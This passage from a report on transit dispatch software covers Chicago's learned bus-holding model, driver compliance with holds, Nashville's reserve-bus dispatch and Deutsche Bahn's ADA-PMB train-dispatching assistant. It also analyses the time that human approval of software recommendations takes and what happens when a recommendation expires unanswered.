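| Passengers on board | Estimated from past averages and the current gap |
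| Passengers boarding | Estimated in the same way |

The third input helps because bunched buses often have a large gap in front of them. The last two inputs are estimates because live passenger counts were not available. If a concert ends near the route, for example, the model could treat a full bus as half empty, and a supervisor at the stop could see the error at once.

The output is a hold time in steps of 30 seconds, starting at 0. A neural network estimates how good the result of each possible hold would be, and the software proposes the hold with the highest estimate. Developers call this design a Deep Q-Network.

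The network learns its estimates in a simulator. Simulated buses travel between stops in times drawn from real records, and simulated passengers make individual trips based on real demand. After each hold, the simulator calculates a reward from the waiting and riding times of everyone affected before the next control stop. Time saved raises the reward and time added lowers it, with weights that the developers choose. Over many simulated trips, training adjusts the network so that its estimates match the rewards that follow. The weights determine how much delay to people on the bus is acceptable for a shorter wait at the stops ahead. That is a policy decision, so an agency that buys such a model should ask for the weights.

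Real drivers don't always wait as long as staff tell them to, so the developers had each simulated driver wait for a random 50 to 100 percent of the instructed hold. Real drivers were less reliable than this. A simulated driver told to hold for two minutes always waited at least one, but a real driver can leave at once. Training the model this way may also lead it to propose longer holds than passengers need, because it has adapted to drivers who cut them short. A driver who follows the instruction exactly would then wait too long.

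### Limits and a fallback

People can't check a neural network's proposed hold by mental arithmetic, and the model can fail when inputs are missing or conditions differ from the simulation. The Chicago team therefore set limits on it. On Route 81, a bus could leave its terminal up to four minutes early if the driver had taken the minimum break. The software proposed no hold for a bus that was already more than five minutes late. Another limit prevented very long holds, but Rodriguez and colleagues don't give its value.

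Anyone writing a specification should check what each limit tests. The published formula for lateness uses the time the bus could leave before any hold. If a bus due out at 8:00 is ready at 8:04 and the model proposes a three-minute hold, the bus passes this test and then leaves seven minutes late. The description of the safeguards suggests that the cap on holds was also meant to prevent this. A specification can avoid the ambiguity by applying the lateness limit to the departure time after the hold.

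A "hold" on Route 81 could mean an early departure because the software counts holds from the earliest permitted departure, four minutes before the timetable. Suppose buses should leave every eight minutes and someone cancels the trip before bus C, leaving a 16-minute gap in front of C and an eight-minute gap behind it. If C leaves four minutes early, both gaps become twelve minutes. The right hold is therefore zero, and the instruction to the driver is to leave four minutes early.

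The even-headway rule was the fallback, and the system offered its result as an alternative to the model's. The rule needs only the two gaps, so it can still work when the passenger estimates are poor. But it relies on the same arrival predictions as the model, so it gives no protection if those are wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report a test for when the model's hold was inappropriate, or a count of how often anyone used the rule instead. Without that count, readers cannot tell how much of the pilots' performance came from the learned model and how much from the simple rule.

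### What "confirm" recorded

Supervisors used a web application on a phone or tablet. It listed the buses due at a control stop, with each bus's arrival time, lateness and proposed hold. Tapping a bus showed details that supervisors had asked for during development, such as the length of the driver's break at the end of the trip and whether another driver was about to take over.

The "confirm" button in this window recorded that the supervisor had told the driver how long to wait, not that the bus had waited. Pressing it stored the time and recalculated the proposals for the buses behind. If the driver then left immediately, those proposals could be based on a hold that had not happened, at least until new position data corrected them.

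Garage clerks could press a "cancel" button when a trip had no driver, which also triggered a recalculation. The button replaced phone and radio messages that had often come late, and it may have helped supervisors as much as the proposed holds did.

### The two pilots

Route 81 runs east-west across northern Chicago and carries more than 8,000 riders on a weekday. In October 2022, driver shortages were causing CTA to cancel 15 to 25 percent of its daily trips. For five days, a supervisor at the Jefferson Park terminal used the application during the morning and afternoon peaks to adjust eastbound departures. Of the 158 trips in the pilot, 80 were logged with an adjusted departure. The other 78 could include trips that needed no change, trips for which the supervisor rejected the proposal, and trips that left before she reached the bus.

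Route 66 is busier, with about 15,000 rides a weekday. Its westbound buses left the terminal at regular intervals but soon lost their spacing in heavy traffic. On afternoons during two weeks in November 2023, two supervisors held buses at three stops where passengers change to rail lines. Drivers already had to wait at these stops if they were early, and many passengers boarded there, so holds were easier to apply and accept. The supervisors gave 174 instructions.

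The table compares each pilot with the two weeks before it. The adjusted change row roughly corrects for the number of trips, since more buses shorten waits even when nobody controls the gaps between them. The correction assumes that the mean wait is proportional to the mean headway.

| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day, before and during | 20.7, 21.2 | 20.9, 22.2 | 43.3, 41.7 |
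| Mean wait in minutes, before and during | 7.25, 6.62 | 8.28, 6.63 | 5.13, 4.83 |
| Change in mean wait | −8.7% | −19.9% | −5.8% |
| Change adjusted for number of trips | about −6% | about −15% | about −9% |
| Passenger load exceeded on one trip in ten, before and during | 56, 54 | 65, 55 | 60, 57 |

The correction reduces the Route 81 afternoon result by about a quarter, because more buses ran during the pilot. It improves the result for Route 66, where fewer buses ran. All three changes are still large enough to matter to passengers.

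The gaps between trips could still have been made much more even. In the Route 81 afternoons, there were 22 trips in three hours, or about one every eight minutes. Perfectly even gaps would have given a mean wait of about four minutes, but passengers' waits averaged more than six and a half.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared individual days with similar numbers of trips, and found that a morning with 21 trips during the Route 81 pilot had about the same mean wait as earlier mornings with 23 or 24. They conclude that control can be worth as much as extra service, and an additional supervisor costs less than more buses and drivers. But on the one pilot morning with 23 trips, waits were hardly shorter than before. The pilot covered only five mornings, so the comparison suggests a saving but is too small to measure it.

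### What caused the improvement

The pilots changed several things at once. On Route 81, where one supervisor had managed every route at the terminal, CTA assigned another to concentrate on this route. On Route 66, where nobody had been controlling the gaps between buses, CTA assigned two supervisors to do so. Staff also had a better display and faster news of cancelled trips. Any of these changes could have shortened waits without a learned model.

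The largest improvement, 19.9 percent on Route 81 in the afternoon, may also overstate the system's effect. Before the pilot, the research team had noticed that the afternoon supervisor managed departures less effectively than the morning one. The afternoon therefore had more room to improve, and a capable colleague working on paper might have achieved much of the gain.

The Route 66 results are better evidence that the holds themselves worked. Waits were the same or worse at stops before the holding points, but clearly shorter after them for the rest of the section that the team studied. Times for passengers changing from other bus routes followed the same pattern. Milder weather or lighter traffic would probably have shortened waits along the whole route. The pattern supports holding as a remedy, but a supervisor using the even-headway rule might have produced the same improvement.

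Separating these causes would take a different trial. An agency could keep the same supervisors and randomly choose, for each peak period, whether to show them no proposal, the rule's hold or the model's hold. If the rule did as well as the model, the agency could use the rule, which its staff can check.

Supervisors on Route 66 also used the screen to decide on short-turns, which the software never proposed. Eight times, they saw that a very late eastbound bus would delay its next westbound trip, and had it turn back a few stops before the terminal. Most of these buses ended up evenly spaced between the buses ahead and behind. Eight cases are too few to measure a benefit, but they show that a log of accepted recommendations will miss some of what staff do with such a system.

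### Why drivers did not wait

On Route 81, only 28 of the 80 adjusted departures were within 45 seconds of the instructed time, a compliance rate of 35 percent. On Route 66, the rate was 56.9 percent (99 of 174). Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervisors who stood at the stops on Route 66 to enforce the holds. But Route 81 also had a supervisor at the terminal, and the two rates measure different things.

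If a supervisor on Route 81 told a driver to leave four minutes early and she left two minutes early, she counted as non-compliant, although she had made half the correction. This may help explain why waits fell so much despite such low compliance. On Route 66, the team had no direct record of whether a bus had waited on purpose, so it estimated how long each stop should have taken from the number of people getting on and off. It counted a hold as carried out if the bus's extra time at the stop exceeded that of 90 percent of buses without an instruction. One in ten buses without an instruction would therefore also pass this test, and a driver who carried out a very short hold might fail it.

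Compliance on Route 81 fell as the instructed departure moved further from the timetable. When told to leave three to five minutes early, every driver who did not comply left later than instructed, closer to the scheduled time. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a similar finding from a rail line in Boston. CTA had told drivers it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot, but a week's exemption probably did little to offset years of training to keep to the timetable. Some drivers also believed leaving late would cut into their break.

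Drivers of non-compliant trips had more seniority on both routes, which agrees with what experienced drivers in Santiago said in an earlier survey. Senior drivers may trust their own judgement more, or have less to fear from a supervisor. But less experienced drivers may lose their spacing more often and so receive different instructions, which would make the comparison less reliable.

Street conditions also gave drivers reasons to leave before a hold ended. Some Route 66 stops were just before a traffic light, so a driver who waited for the full hold risked another red light. A driver may also refuse to wait where the bus would block traffic. In such cases, non-compliance is useful feedback on a bad proposal, and an agency that treats every early departure as disobedience will lose that feedback.

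### When non-compliance does most harm

A holding strategy can still work when compliance is low. *Quantifying the effects of driver non-compliance and communication system failure* (Phillips, del Rio and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a simulation. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 88 percent of the possible benefit remained when every bus had a 50 percent chance of following each instruction. The benefit fell much further when a fixed set of buses never complied.

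*Limitations in the Implementation of Real-Time Information Control Strategies Preventing Bus Bunching* (Phillips, Muñoz and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the work, shows how much the pattern matters. It reports a simulation of 15 buses on a route with 30 stops, in which an optimisation program chose the holds. The team ran the simulation once with full-length holds and once with every hold cut in half, because the program tended to overcorrect. The table shows how much of the best result remained when drivers ignored instructions at random.

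| Holds carried out | Benefit with half-length holds | Benefit with full-length holds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 80% | 99% | 86% |
| 50% | 66% | 81% |
| 30% | 27% | 54% |
| 10% | −75% | −29% |

A negative figure means that passengers were worse off than without the strategy. At 50 percent compliance, the benefit was 66 or 81 percent, depending on how long the holds were. Both are below the 88 percent in the later article. The figure varies with the settings, so 88 percent isn't a reliable forecast for an agency's own routes.

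Full-length holds gave better results when drivers carried out only 80 percent of them, because the skipped holds offset the program's overreaction. When drivers followed half the instructions or fewer, full-length holds also outperformed half-length ones. A setting that assumes full compliance can therefore be wrong in actual service, so a supplier should adjust the setting after measuring how often drivers comply.

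The results were much worse when certain buses never waited. With half-length holds, one such bus out of 15 reduced the benefit to 80 percent of its full value, and two reduced it to 60 percent. With four, only a third remained, and with six the strategy did more harm than good. One bus that never waited did slightly more damage than buses randomly ignoring 40 percent of all holds. Longer holds for the other buses did not make up for the damage. A bus that skips one hold at random can correct its spacing at the next stop, but a bus that skips every hold keeps catching up to the bus in front.

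Rodriguez and colleagues use the random case to support their finding that waits fell despite low compliance. Their seniority data point towards the less favorable case, in which the same drivers repeatedly ignore instructions. The average compliance rate of 35 percent on Route 81 fits either explanation. To tell them apart, an agency would have to count compliance separately for each driver or vehicle. This count would also pick up broken equipment, because a bus with a failed display produces the same record as a driver who always refuses.

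Telling the software which buses will not wait may not help. In the 2013 simulation, it made the gaps between buses more irregular. The optimisation program did not allow buses to overtake each other, so when one bus was set to keep moving, the program also stopped proposing holds for the bus in front. A simpler rule for terminal departures worked better. Combined with holds along the route, it still had some benefit at every level of random compliance the team tested, including 10 percent.

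### Sending a reserve bus before a disruption

Holding can even out the gaps between running buses, but it can't replace one that has broken down. WeGo Public Transit in Nashville tries to keep about five spare buses for this purpose. Talusan, Laszka and colleagues (2024) worked with the agency on software that determines when to send a spare bus and where it should wait before a problem occurs, described in *An Online Approach to Solving Public Transit Stationing and Dispatch Problem*.

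The software can leave an idle spare bus where it is, move it to one of 25 waiting places, or send it to take over a trip. It considers moves every 15 minutes. It first generates 20 possible versions of the next hour from forecasts of passenger numbers, travel times and breakdowns. In each version it tries out many sequences of decisions, focusing more on those that have scored well so far. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, is common in game-playing programs. The score rises with the number of passengers who board and falls with the miles that spare buses drive empty. The software proposes the action with the best average score across the 20 versions.

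In simulation, the software served about 2 percent more passengers than a simple rule that sent a spare as soon as a bus broke down or left enough people behind. It also cut empty driving by about 40 percent. When the team used actual passenger records instead of generated ones, crowding and breakdowns were so rare that both methods served everyone they could, and the software's only advantage was fewer empty miles. The simple rule also lacked the local knowledge that WeGo's staff apply, so the staff might have done better than the rule.

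Controllers would find these proposals harder to approve than a hold. In one simulated evening, the simple rule had sent out every spare by about 19:40, just before a crowded trip that needed one. The software had kept a bus back and served 18 percent more passengers over the same period. To approve that, a controller would have had to leave a bus parked while she could see passengers waiting, because of a crowd that had not yet formed. If she overrules such proposals whenever she sees people waiting, the agency will in effect be using the simple rule again. A display could help by showing in how many of the 20 versions the parked bus proved more useful later. She would have good reason to wait if the count were 19, but not if it were 11.

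Vanderbilt University's *AI system used to improve Nashville public transit takes top honors* (2024) reports that WeGo was testing Vectura, a dashboard that brings such tools together for its staff. *An End-to-End Solution for Public Transit Stationing and Dispatch Problem* (Talusan, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the evaluation to data from a second Tennessee agency and reported the same gains of 2 and 40 percent. Those figures measure the quality of the proposals in a model of the city, before any controller has accepted or refused one.

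### Holds and skipped stations in New York

*A Real-Time Service Management Decision Support System for Train Dispatching* (Wood, Stasko and colleagues, 2018) describes software that New York City Transit built for the subway. The software uses simple headway tests to find trains that might benefit from being held or skipping a station. It then estimates how much passenger time each action would save overall, using typical numbers of riders between each pair of stations. It shows controllers, whom the agency calls train dispatchers, only the actions whose estimated benefit exceeds a set threshold.

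The estimate subtracts the time some passengers lose from the time others save. Suppose a late train carries 300 people and skipping the next station saves 40 seconds. If ten passengers wanted to get off there, the other 290 save about 193 minutes in total. The ten passengers and 15 more waiting on the platform each lose five minutes, or 125 minutes in total. The net saving is 68 minutes, before counting riders further down the line. If the system showed only proposals that saved at least 100 minutes, the controller would not see this one.

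Unlike the Chicago list of holds for every approaching bus, the threshold filters out proposals that are hardly worth the controller's attention. But a net figure doesn't show who loses time. In the example, 25 people lose five minutes each so that 290 can gain less than a minute each. A controller who knows that the station serves a hospital, or that the platform is already crowded, may have good reason to refuse the proposal. She can make that judgement only if the screen shows the losses separately from the gains.

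Wood and colleagues report, as an initial observation, that a pilot version had been running in the control centre for several months and seemed to save passengers a lot of time. This is weaker evidence than the Chicago before-and-after comparison. Such software's own estimates of the time its proposals save cannot confirm the observation, because the estimates would rest on the same assumptions about passengers as the proposals.

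## Fitting approval into the time available

A recommendation has value only while somebody can still act on it. Some of the warning time has gone before a controller sees the proposal, because the data took time to arrive and the software took time to calculate. More goes after she accepts it, while she passes the instruction on and someone else carries it out. What remains is the margin:

$$m = L - (a + c + d + p + e)$$

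$L$ is the lead time, from the moment the data describe to the last moment the action would still work. $a$ is the data age, $c$ the computing time, $d$ the time a person needs to notice, understand and decide, $p$ the time to pass the instruction on, and $e$ the time to carry it out. If $m$ is negative, the approval comes too late.

The deadline for approving a recommendation usually comes before the problem it is meant to prevent. Two trains may be due to conflict at a junction in six minutes, but if the remedy is to hold one at a station, the dispatcher must approve it before that train departs. A supplier who advertises six minutes' warning may be measuring the time until the conflict instead of the time until the departure.

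On a bus route, the time for approval can run out quickly. Suppose the latest data show bus C two minutes from the stop where it should wait, but the data are already 30 seconds old. If the controller takes 45 seconds to decide and the radio call takes another 60, the driver hears about the hold 15 seconds after reaching the stop, when she may have already pulled away.

The Chicago software calculated the final hold as the bus arrived, so supervisors along the route could act on it only while the bus was at the stop. Supervisors at a terminal have more time because drivers take their breaks there. Most of the earlier pilots that Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed also relied on radio or on staff speaking to drivers in person, but those in Stockholm, Santiago, Atlanta and San Sebastián showed the guidance on board, which makes $p$ very short.

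Data can be old for reasons unrelated to the street or the track. Deutsche Bahn told ZDFheute that short-notice platform changes now appear in its passenger app after about two seconds, down from about 60 (*Deutsche Bahn will Kundenkommunikation mit KI verbessern*). A paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag, lists a target for December 2026 of at most ten seconds' lag between station displays and the app. A control centre may get its data faster than passengers do, but an agency should measure the delay at the screen where the recommendation appears.

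### How ADA-PMB calculates a recommendation

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs the tracks, is piloting a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB in several regions. Most of the published detail comes from its developers, including Hannah Richta, head of the company's algorithms unit. Zieger and Richta describe how it works.

Each cycle starts with a snapshot of the traffic, which combines the track layout, signals and closures with the timetable, the latest train positions and the routes that the interlocking has already set. The software limits this to one area and period, then lists the routes and speeds available to each train. Every train must be able to stop at each main signal and start again. In a simple example with one stretch of track between two signals, this requirement alone produces ten possible speed profiles.

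The software then builds a mathematical model for choosing each train's route, speed profile and place in the order. The aim is to minimise total delay at stations that serve passengers or other customers, with more weight on priority trains. The model also includes rules that a valid plan must obey, such as minimum running times and separation between trains.

A commercial program, Gurobi, searches for the best plan. It uses a technique called branch and bound, which divides the possible plans into groups and calculates the lowest delay that any plan in a group could achieve. If that figure is worse than the best plan found so far, the program can discard the whole group without looking inside it. The search therefore produces two numbers: the delay of the best plan found, and a bound that no plan can beat. The distance between them is the gap:

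$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{delay of best plan found} - \text{bound}}{\text{delay of best plan found}}$$

DB stops the search after 60 seconds and uses the result only if the gap is at most 10 percent. Suppose the best plan found has a total delay of 60 minutes. If the bound is 55 minutes, the gap is about 8 percent and the software keeps the plan. If the bound is 50 minutes, the gap is about 17 percent and the software drops it. The dropped plan may still be the best possible, because the search may have found it but run out of time to prove it.

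The trains keep moving during the search, so a final step compares the plan with the current state of the tracks and trains, and tries to follow the planned speeds and times from there. The software then turns the result into recommendations a train dispatcher can read: let one train overtake another, change the order in which trains join a line, change where they pass each other, or send a train to a different track. Each recommendation shows the trains, the place and the time remaining.

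The model usually looks 20 minutes ahead, since too much changes over longer periods. It has to look further ahead on single-track lines where the passing places are far apart. DB set the look-ahead at 30 minutes in Munich, according to slides Richta (2025) presented at a railway technology colloquium. A longer look-ahead gives people more time to respond but makes the model larger.

### Where the 60 seconds go

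The number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of trains. In *Self-organizing railway traffic management*, Naldini, Oddi and colleagues (2026) simulated a 60-kilometre line in northern Italy and found that a single train could have up to 64,512 alternative routes. Most of these come from stations with several platforms, because the number of options at each station multiplies with the number at the next.

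DB therefore limits the size of each area. Zieger and Richta's example of the kind of target DB sets is that at least 90 percent of runs at peak times should reach the 10 percent gap. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that ADA-PMB produces recommendations every minute. At that rate, a system that only just meets the target fails to produce a usable plan six times an hour. These failures probably come in clusters, since the model is hardest to solve when many trains are late, which is when the dispatcher most needs a plan.

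Dividing the network also creates delay. Suppose the software for one area schedules a fast train to overtake a slow one just before both enter the next area. The next area's software needs this result, or it will plan for the trains in the wrong order. Neighbouring areas share such results, but their runs finish at different times, so the two plans may take several runs to agree. A dispatcher near a boundary may see a recommendation change two or three times in as many minutes.

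Machine learning helps give the solver a good starting point. Much of the traffic is the same as in the previous run, so the software first reuses as much of the last plan as it can as hints. For trains where the old plan no longer fits, a model trained on past traffic and solutions predicts a speed profile. The solver can ignore any hint. According to Richta's slides, these predictions bring an improvement of up to about 10 percent. The team also tried predicting whether two trains should swap places, but this brought no significant gain and is not in use. Richta (2023) had shown that version in *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit*.

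### Why DB put optimisation at the core

A simpler program would resolve conflicts one at a time. This is fast, but resolving one conflict can create another. Suppose a regional train and a suburban train need the same junction. Holding the regional train delays it two minutes, and holding the suburban train delays it three, so a program that compares only these two delays holds the regional train. But the regional train, now running two minutes late, blocks an express and delays it four minutes. The total delay is six minutes, when holding the suburban train would have caused only three. ADA-PMB plans for all the trains in its area together, so it can find the three-minute option.

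A learned model might find it too, and would answer almost at once, but DB had a legal reason not to rely on one. As the infrastructure manager, DB InfraGO must not favour any train company, including Deutsche Bahn's own. Zieger and Richta argue that a learned model is largely a black box, so it is hard to explain why it held one company's train and not another's, or to prove that the decision was the best available. An optimisation model has a written objective and rules, so DB could disclose how ADA-PMB works to the German regulator, the Federal Network Agency. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, names this as a main argument for the method.

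DB Regio, the group's regional train company, made the opposite choice and uses reinforcement learning in its own dispatching assistant in Stuttgart and Munich. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) describes the assistant as a tool for the company's own dispatchers, who look after its passengers, vehicles and staff. These dispatchers don't decide between competing companies on shared track, so they have less need to prove that they are neutral.

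The proof shows only that a plan is close to the best one for the model and the snapshot, so it does not protect against a wrong train position or unfair priorities. Many plans can also lie within the 10 percent, with different trains waiting in each. The hints, some of which come from machine learning, may influence which of these plans the solver finds first. To check neutrality, an auditor could count how often each company's trains wait in accepted plans over several months.

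A regulator can spend weeks studying the objective and the rules, but a dispatcher has less than a minute and sees only the result. The method makes ADA-PMB easier to defend to the regulator, but it may not make individual recommendations easier for the dispatcher to judge.

### From the recommendation to the signal

In the pilots, recommendations appear in a separate window beside the central control system. The dispatcher reads one, then looks for the place and the train numbers on the other screen. If the recommendation seems reasonable, she phones the signal setter for that area and gives the instruction. Zieger and Richta call this arrangement unsatisfactory and report that recommendations go unused, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts.

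The available figures don't show how often this happens. In Frankfurt, DB compared the recommended order for trains joining a line with what the trains then did. They ran as recommended 7,183 times (70 percent) and differently 3,048 times. When they ran as recommended, their "relative position", apparently a measure of lateness, was better by 100 seconds on average, although the effect varied widely between places. DB was already presenting the 70 percent and 100-second figures in early 2024, so they don't describe the newer pilots.

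The 70 percent includes cases in which the dispatcher would have chosen the same order without help, or never looked at the window. The 30 percent mixes proposals she rejected with those she didn't reach in time. These call for different remedies: better proposals in the first case, and a faster process in the second. The window has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the feedback is anonymous and voluntary, so it can't separate the two either.

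DB plans to move the recommendations into the central control system. A warning sign will mark the conflict on the dispatcher's normal display. When she clicks on it, she will see the proposed solution, such as having one train overtake another at station X, and can accept or reject it. If she accepts, the recommendation will appear on the signal setter's screen, and he can also accept or reject it. The two will need to talk only if they disagree.

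The second acceptance adds a safety check to the dispatcher's judgement of the traffic. Where no dispatcher watches a line, DB intends to send the recommendation straight to the signal setter. This saves a step, but the signal setter then judges both traffic and safety alone.

The integration depended on a new dispatching system, which DB put into service at the end of June 2025 (Sindl and Schnick, 2025, *Erfolgreicher Start des neuen Dispositionssystems*). The telephone calls are due to end at the end of 2027, according to Trackopedia, and Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* also gives 2027 for a fully digital process. Until then, the calculations in the pilots take seconds, but the procedure still relies on the telephone.

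### A five-minute warning, second by second

In the illustrative timeline below, the 60 seconds of computing is ADA-PMB's limit. The other times are assumptions, because Zieger and Richta describe the steps without timing them. In the last column, a message on the signal setter's screen replaces the call, and he has 15 seconds to read and accept it.

| Step | With a telephone call | With acceptance on screen |
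|---|---|---|
| Data age | 30 s | 30 s |
| Computing | 60 s | 60 s |
| Reading and deciding | 45 s | 45 s |
| Passing the instruction on | 60 s | 15 s |
| Carrying it out | 15 s | 15 s |
| Total | 210 s | 165 s |
| Left of a five-minute warning | 90 s | 135 s |

With the call, 90 seconds remain, which is enough for one busy line or a question from the signal setter, but probably not both. Removing the call saves 60 seconds, but the signal setter's own acceptance takes 15. The dispatcher may save more time because she no longer has to search for the trains on a second screen.

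The difference is much larger when several conflicts arise together. Suppose one run produces four recommendations after 90 seconds, all with the same five-minute limit. Carrying out the instruction takes the last 15 seconds, so 195 seconds remain for decisions and messages. By telephone, each recommendation occupies the dispatcher for 105 seconds. She finishes the first in time, but the second takes until 210 seconds, which is 15 seconds too late. On screen, each takes her 45 seconds, and she can start the next while the signal setter reads the previous one. She can handle all four in time, though the fourth finishes exactly at the limit.

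This may explain why dispatchers don't use recommendations under stress, even if they trust them. In a pilot that tests the process on quiet afternoons, with one conflict at a time, the telephone would work well enough.

A faster calculation would save less time. If the 10 percent gain from machine learning refers to running time, it would save about six seconds of a 60-second run. DB aims for less than 30 seconds on suburban networks, where trains run at similar speeds, which would save half a minute. A slower calculation can use up the whole margin. Naldini and colleagues allow three minutes of computing in their simulation, which produces a new decision every five minutes and applies it without human approval. With three minutes in the first column of the table, the total would be 330 seconds, which is 30 seconds too long.

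Richta writes that the greatest challenge is connecting an AI application to existing systems and working processes. She repeats a rule of thumb that IT and change management take 95 percent of the resources in such projects and the algorithms 5 percent. The exact split is impossible to check, but the timeline supports the general point. An agency with a limited budget should time the whole process before it pays for a faster model.

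### How long people take

Few good measurements seem to exist of how long transit controllers take to answer a recommendation. The closest measurement comes from the Copenhagen emergency calls, in which dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Those dispatchers were already on the phone with the caller and knew the case, so a bus controller who has to switch from another problem will probably need longer.

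DB has saved time in another procedure by replacing dictation with a screen. Signal setters sometimes have to give drivers a formal written order, for example to slow down over damaged track. Traditionally, the signal setter reads the order out by radio or telephone and the driver repeats it. In December 2025, on a line west of Munich, sending the orders to the driver's tablet cut the whole process from about ten minutes per train to two or three, according to DB InfraGO's *Digitaler Befehl* (2026).

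The time saved on recommendations would be much smaller. The old procedure was unusually long because orders on that line required a separate form for each slow section, while an informal call about which of two trains should go first requires no forms. Still, the figure shows that dictation and repetition can take several times as long as the rest of the process.

Many approvals can come too late even when the average response time is within the limit. In the telephone version of the timeline, 195 seconds are available for deciding and calling. If the two steps take 105 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the times follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of approvals come too late. If the average rises to 165 seconds in a busy hour and the standard deviation stays the same, 31 percent come too late. Real response times usually have a long tail, so an agency should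 plan around the time within which nine out of ten responses are completed, measured at the peak.

To measure how long each step takes, the system has to store five timestamps for each recommendation: when it appeared, when someone opened it, when someone answered, when the instruction reached the person carrying it out, and when the action began. Without the opening time, an auditor can't distinguish a controller who thought for a minute from one who noticed the message after 55 seconds and answered in five.

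Shortening the decision itself is risky. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) examines how algorithms might help the emergency dispatchers who send specialist medical teams. For the dispatchers, human oversight would be meaningful only if the person overseeing the decision had been able to review the information from the call. They would also want to see the intermediate steps they would have gone through themselves. They use some information that isn't in any system, such as their memory of where the teams are and their predictions, based on experience, of when each will be free.

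A specification that allows ten seconds for a decision may leave time to press a button but not to compare the proposal with anything. If the people who do the job say they need 45 seconds to check a case, the extra time has to come from another step or from an earlier warning.

### Expiry times

Every recommendation should have a deadline after which nobody can accept it. The system calculates this deadline by counting back from the last moment when the action would still be useful. In the telephone timeline, that moment comes at 300 seconds. Subtracting 15 seconds for carrying out the instruction and 60 for the call puts the deadline at 225 seconds. The recommendation appeared at 90 seconds, so the dispatcher has 135 seconds to accept it. If she can accept it on screen, she has 180 seconds.

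ADA-PMB already shows the dispatcher how much time remains to communicate with the signal setter, which is more useful than the time until the trains meet. If she saw only the time until the trains meet, she might accept a proposal with a minute left and fail to reach the signal setter by telephone in time.

A countdown also puts pressure on the dispatcher to accept a recommendation without checking it. Hiding the countdown until the last 30 seconds would reduce the pressure but make it harder to decide which of several recommendations to read first. A short expiry time will discard some recommendations that would still have worked, while a long one will let the dispatcher approve some that no longer work. The log should record expired recommendations separately from rejected ones so that a lack of time isn't mistaken for distrust of the software.

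ADA-PMB can finish another run while the dispatcher is still reading the last result. If the display replaces the proposal immediately, she may accept a proposal she hasn't read, but if it waits, she may accept one that the software no longer recommends. A reasonable compromise is to keep the proposal on screen once she has opened it, mark it if a new run no longer supports it, and require her to open the new proposal before she can accept that one.

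### Checking again before the action

Approval takes time, and traffic changes in the meantime. In the telephone timeline, the data behind the recommendation are 195 seconds old when the signal setter starts to act. A train travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers 6.5 kilometres in that time. ADA-PMB's final step updates the plan before the dispatcher sees it, but can't account for what happens while she reads and telephones, so the signal setter has to catch any changes during that period.

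Deutsche Bahn's written orders include such a check. The driver opens the order on a tablet and acknowledges it after the system has compared locations, according to the company's *Faktenblatt Digitaler Befehl* (2026). Because the comparison takes place when the order is about to apply, it can catch an order that was correct when the signal setter wrote it but no longer fits the train's position.

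On a bus route, the second check can repeat the calculation. Suppose a controller approves a two-minute hold for a bus with a six-minute gap in front and a ten-minute gap behind. By the time the bus reaches the stop, the gap behind has shrunk to seven minutes. The even-headway rule now gives a hold of 30 seconds. A two-minute hold would leave eight minutes in front and five behind, which is less even than with no hold.

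The controller approved a two-minute hold, so the system shouldn't send the shorter one on its own. It could ask her again, but the bus might leave before she answers. An agency can avoid this by having controllers approve a limit, such as "hold for up to two minutes if the gap behind is still larger". The shorter hold is then within what she approved. But she is approving a small rule instead of one action, and has to understand what it allows.

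The agency also has to decide how much a recommendation must change to cancel an approval. If a ten-second difference is enough, controllers will have to approve the same hold repeatedly during the peak, but a five-minute limit would make the check almost useless. Staff can use shadow mode to compare each proposed action with what the software would have proposed a few minutes later, and set the limit where the difference begins to matter to passengers.

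It also helps to word the instruction so that a delay does less damage. If the message arrives late, "wait two minutes" leads to a later departure, whereas "leave at 8:21" leads to the same departure as long as the bus is still there.

### When nobody answers

A specification has to state what happens when a recommendation expires without an answer, and each option has a drawback.

| Result | Where it suits | Cost |
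|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | The current plan is tolerable | More proposals lapse when staff are busiest |
| The system asks someone else | Another qualified person is on duty | The second person has less time and may be busy with the same disruption |
| The action goes ahead | The action is minor and easy to reverse | Nobody may have looked at it |

For holds and changes in the order of trains, letting the proposal lapse is usually the sensible default, because the service continues as it would have without the software. But if a late train will block a single-track line for half an hour, letting the proposal lapse may be the most harmful of the three results.

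Asking a colleague works only if the system does it early enough. In the telephone timeline, the dispatcher has 135 seconds to accept. If the system passes the proposal on after 60 seconds, a colleague has 75 seconds left and needs 45 of them to read it. The system must also withdraw the proposal from the first dispatcher's screen or show there that a colleague has it, because two people answering at once could give contradictory instructions.

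If the action goes ahead when the controller doesn't answer, the controller has a veto window, and its length should be set as carefully as an expiry time. A 20-second window gives no real chance to object if controllers usually take 40 seconds to open a message. The log has to record "no answer" separately from approval, because counting silence as approval would inflate the acceptance rate most when controllers are too busy to read.

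Each step can have its own default for when nobody responds. In DB's planned process, a proposal could lapse if the dispatcher ignored it. If the dispatcher accepted it but the signal setter didn't respond, the default could be a telephone call, which is easier to justify once one person has judged the plan worth carrying out.

### When seconds decide

Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve them. At 100 kilometres an hour, a train that has passed a stop signal travels more than half a kilometre in the 20 seconds that the Copenhagen dispatchers took to respond. Automatic train protection therefore brakes without human approval. Automatic emergency braking in cars does the same, often with only a second or two before a collision.

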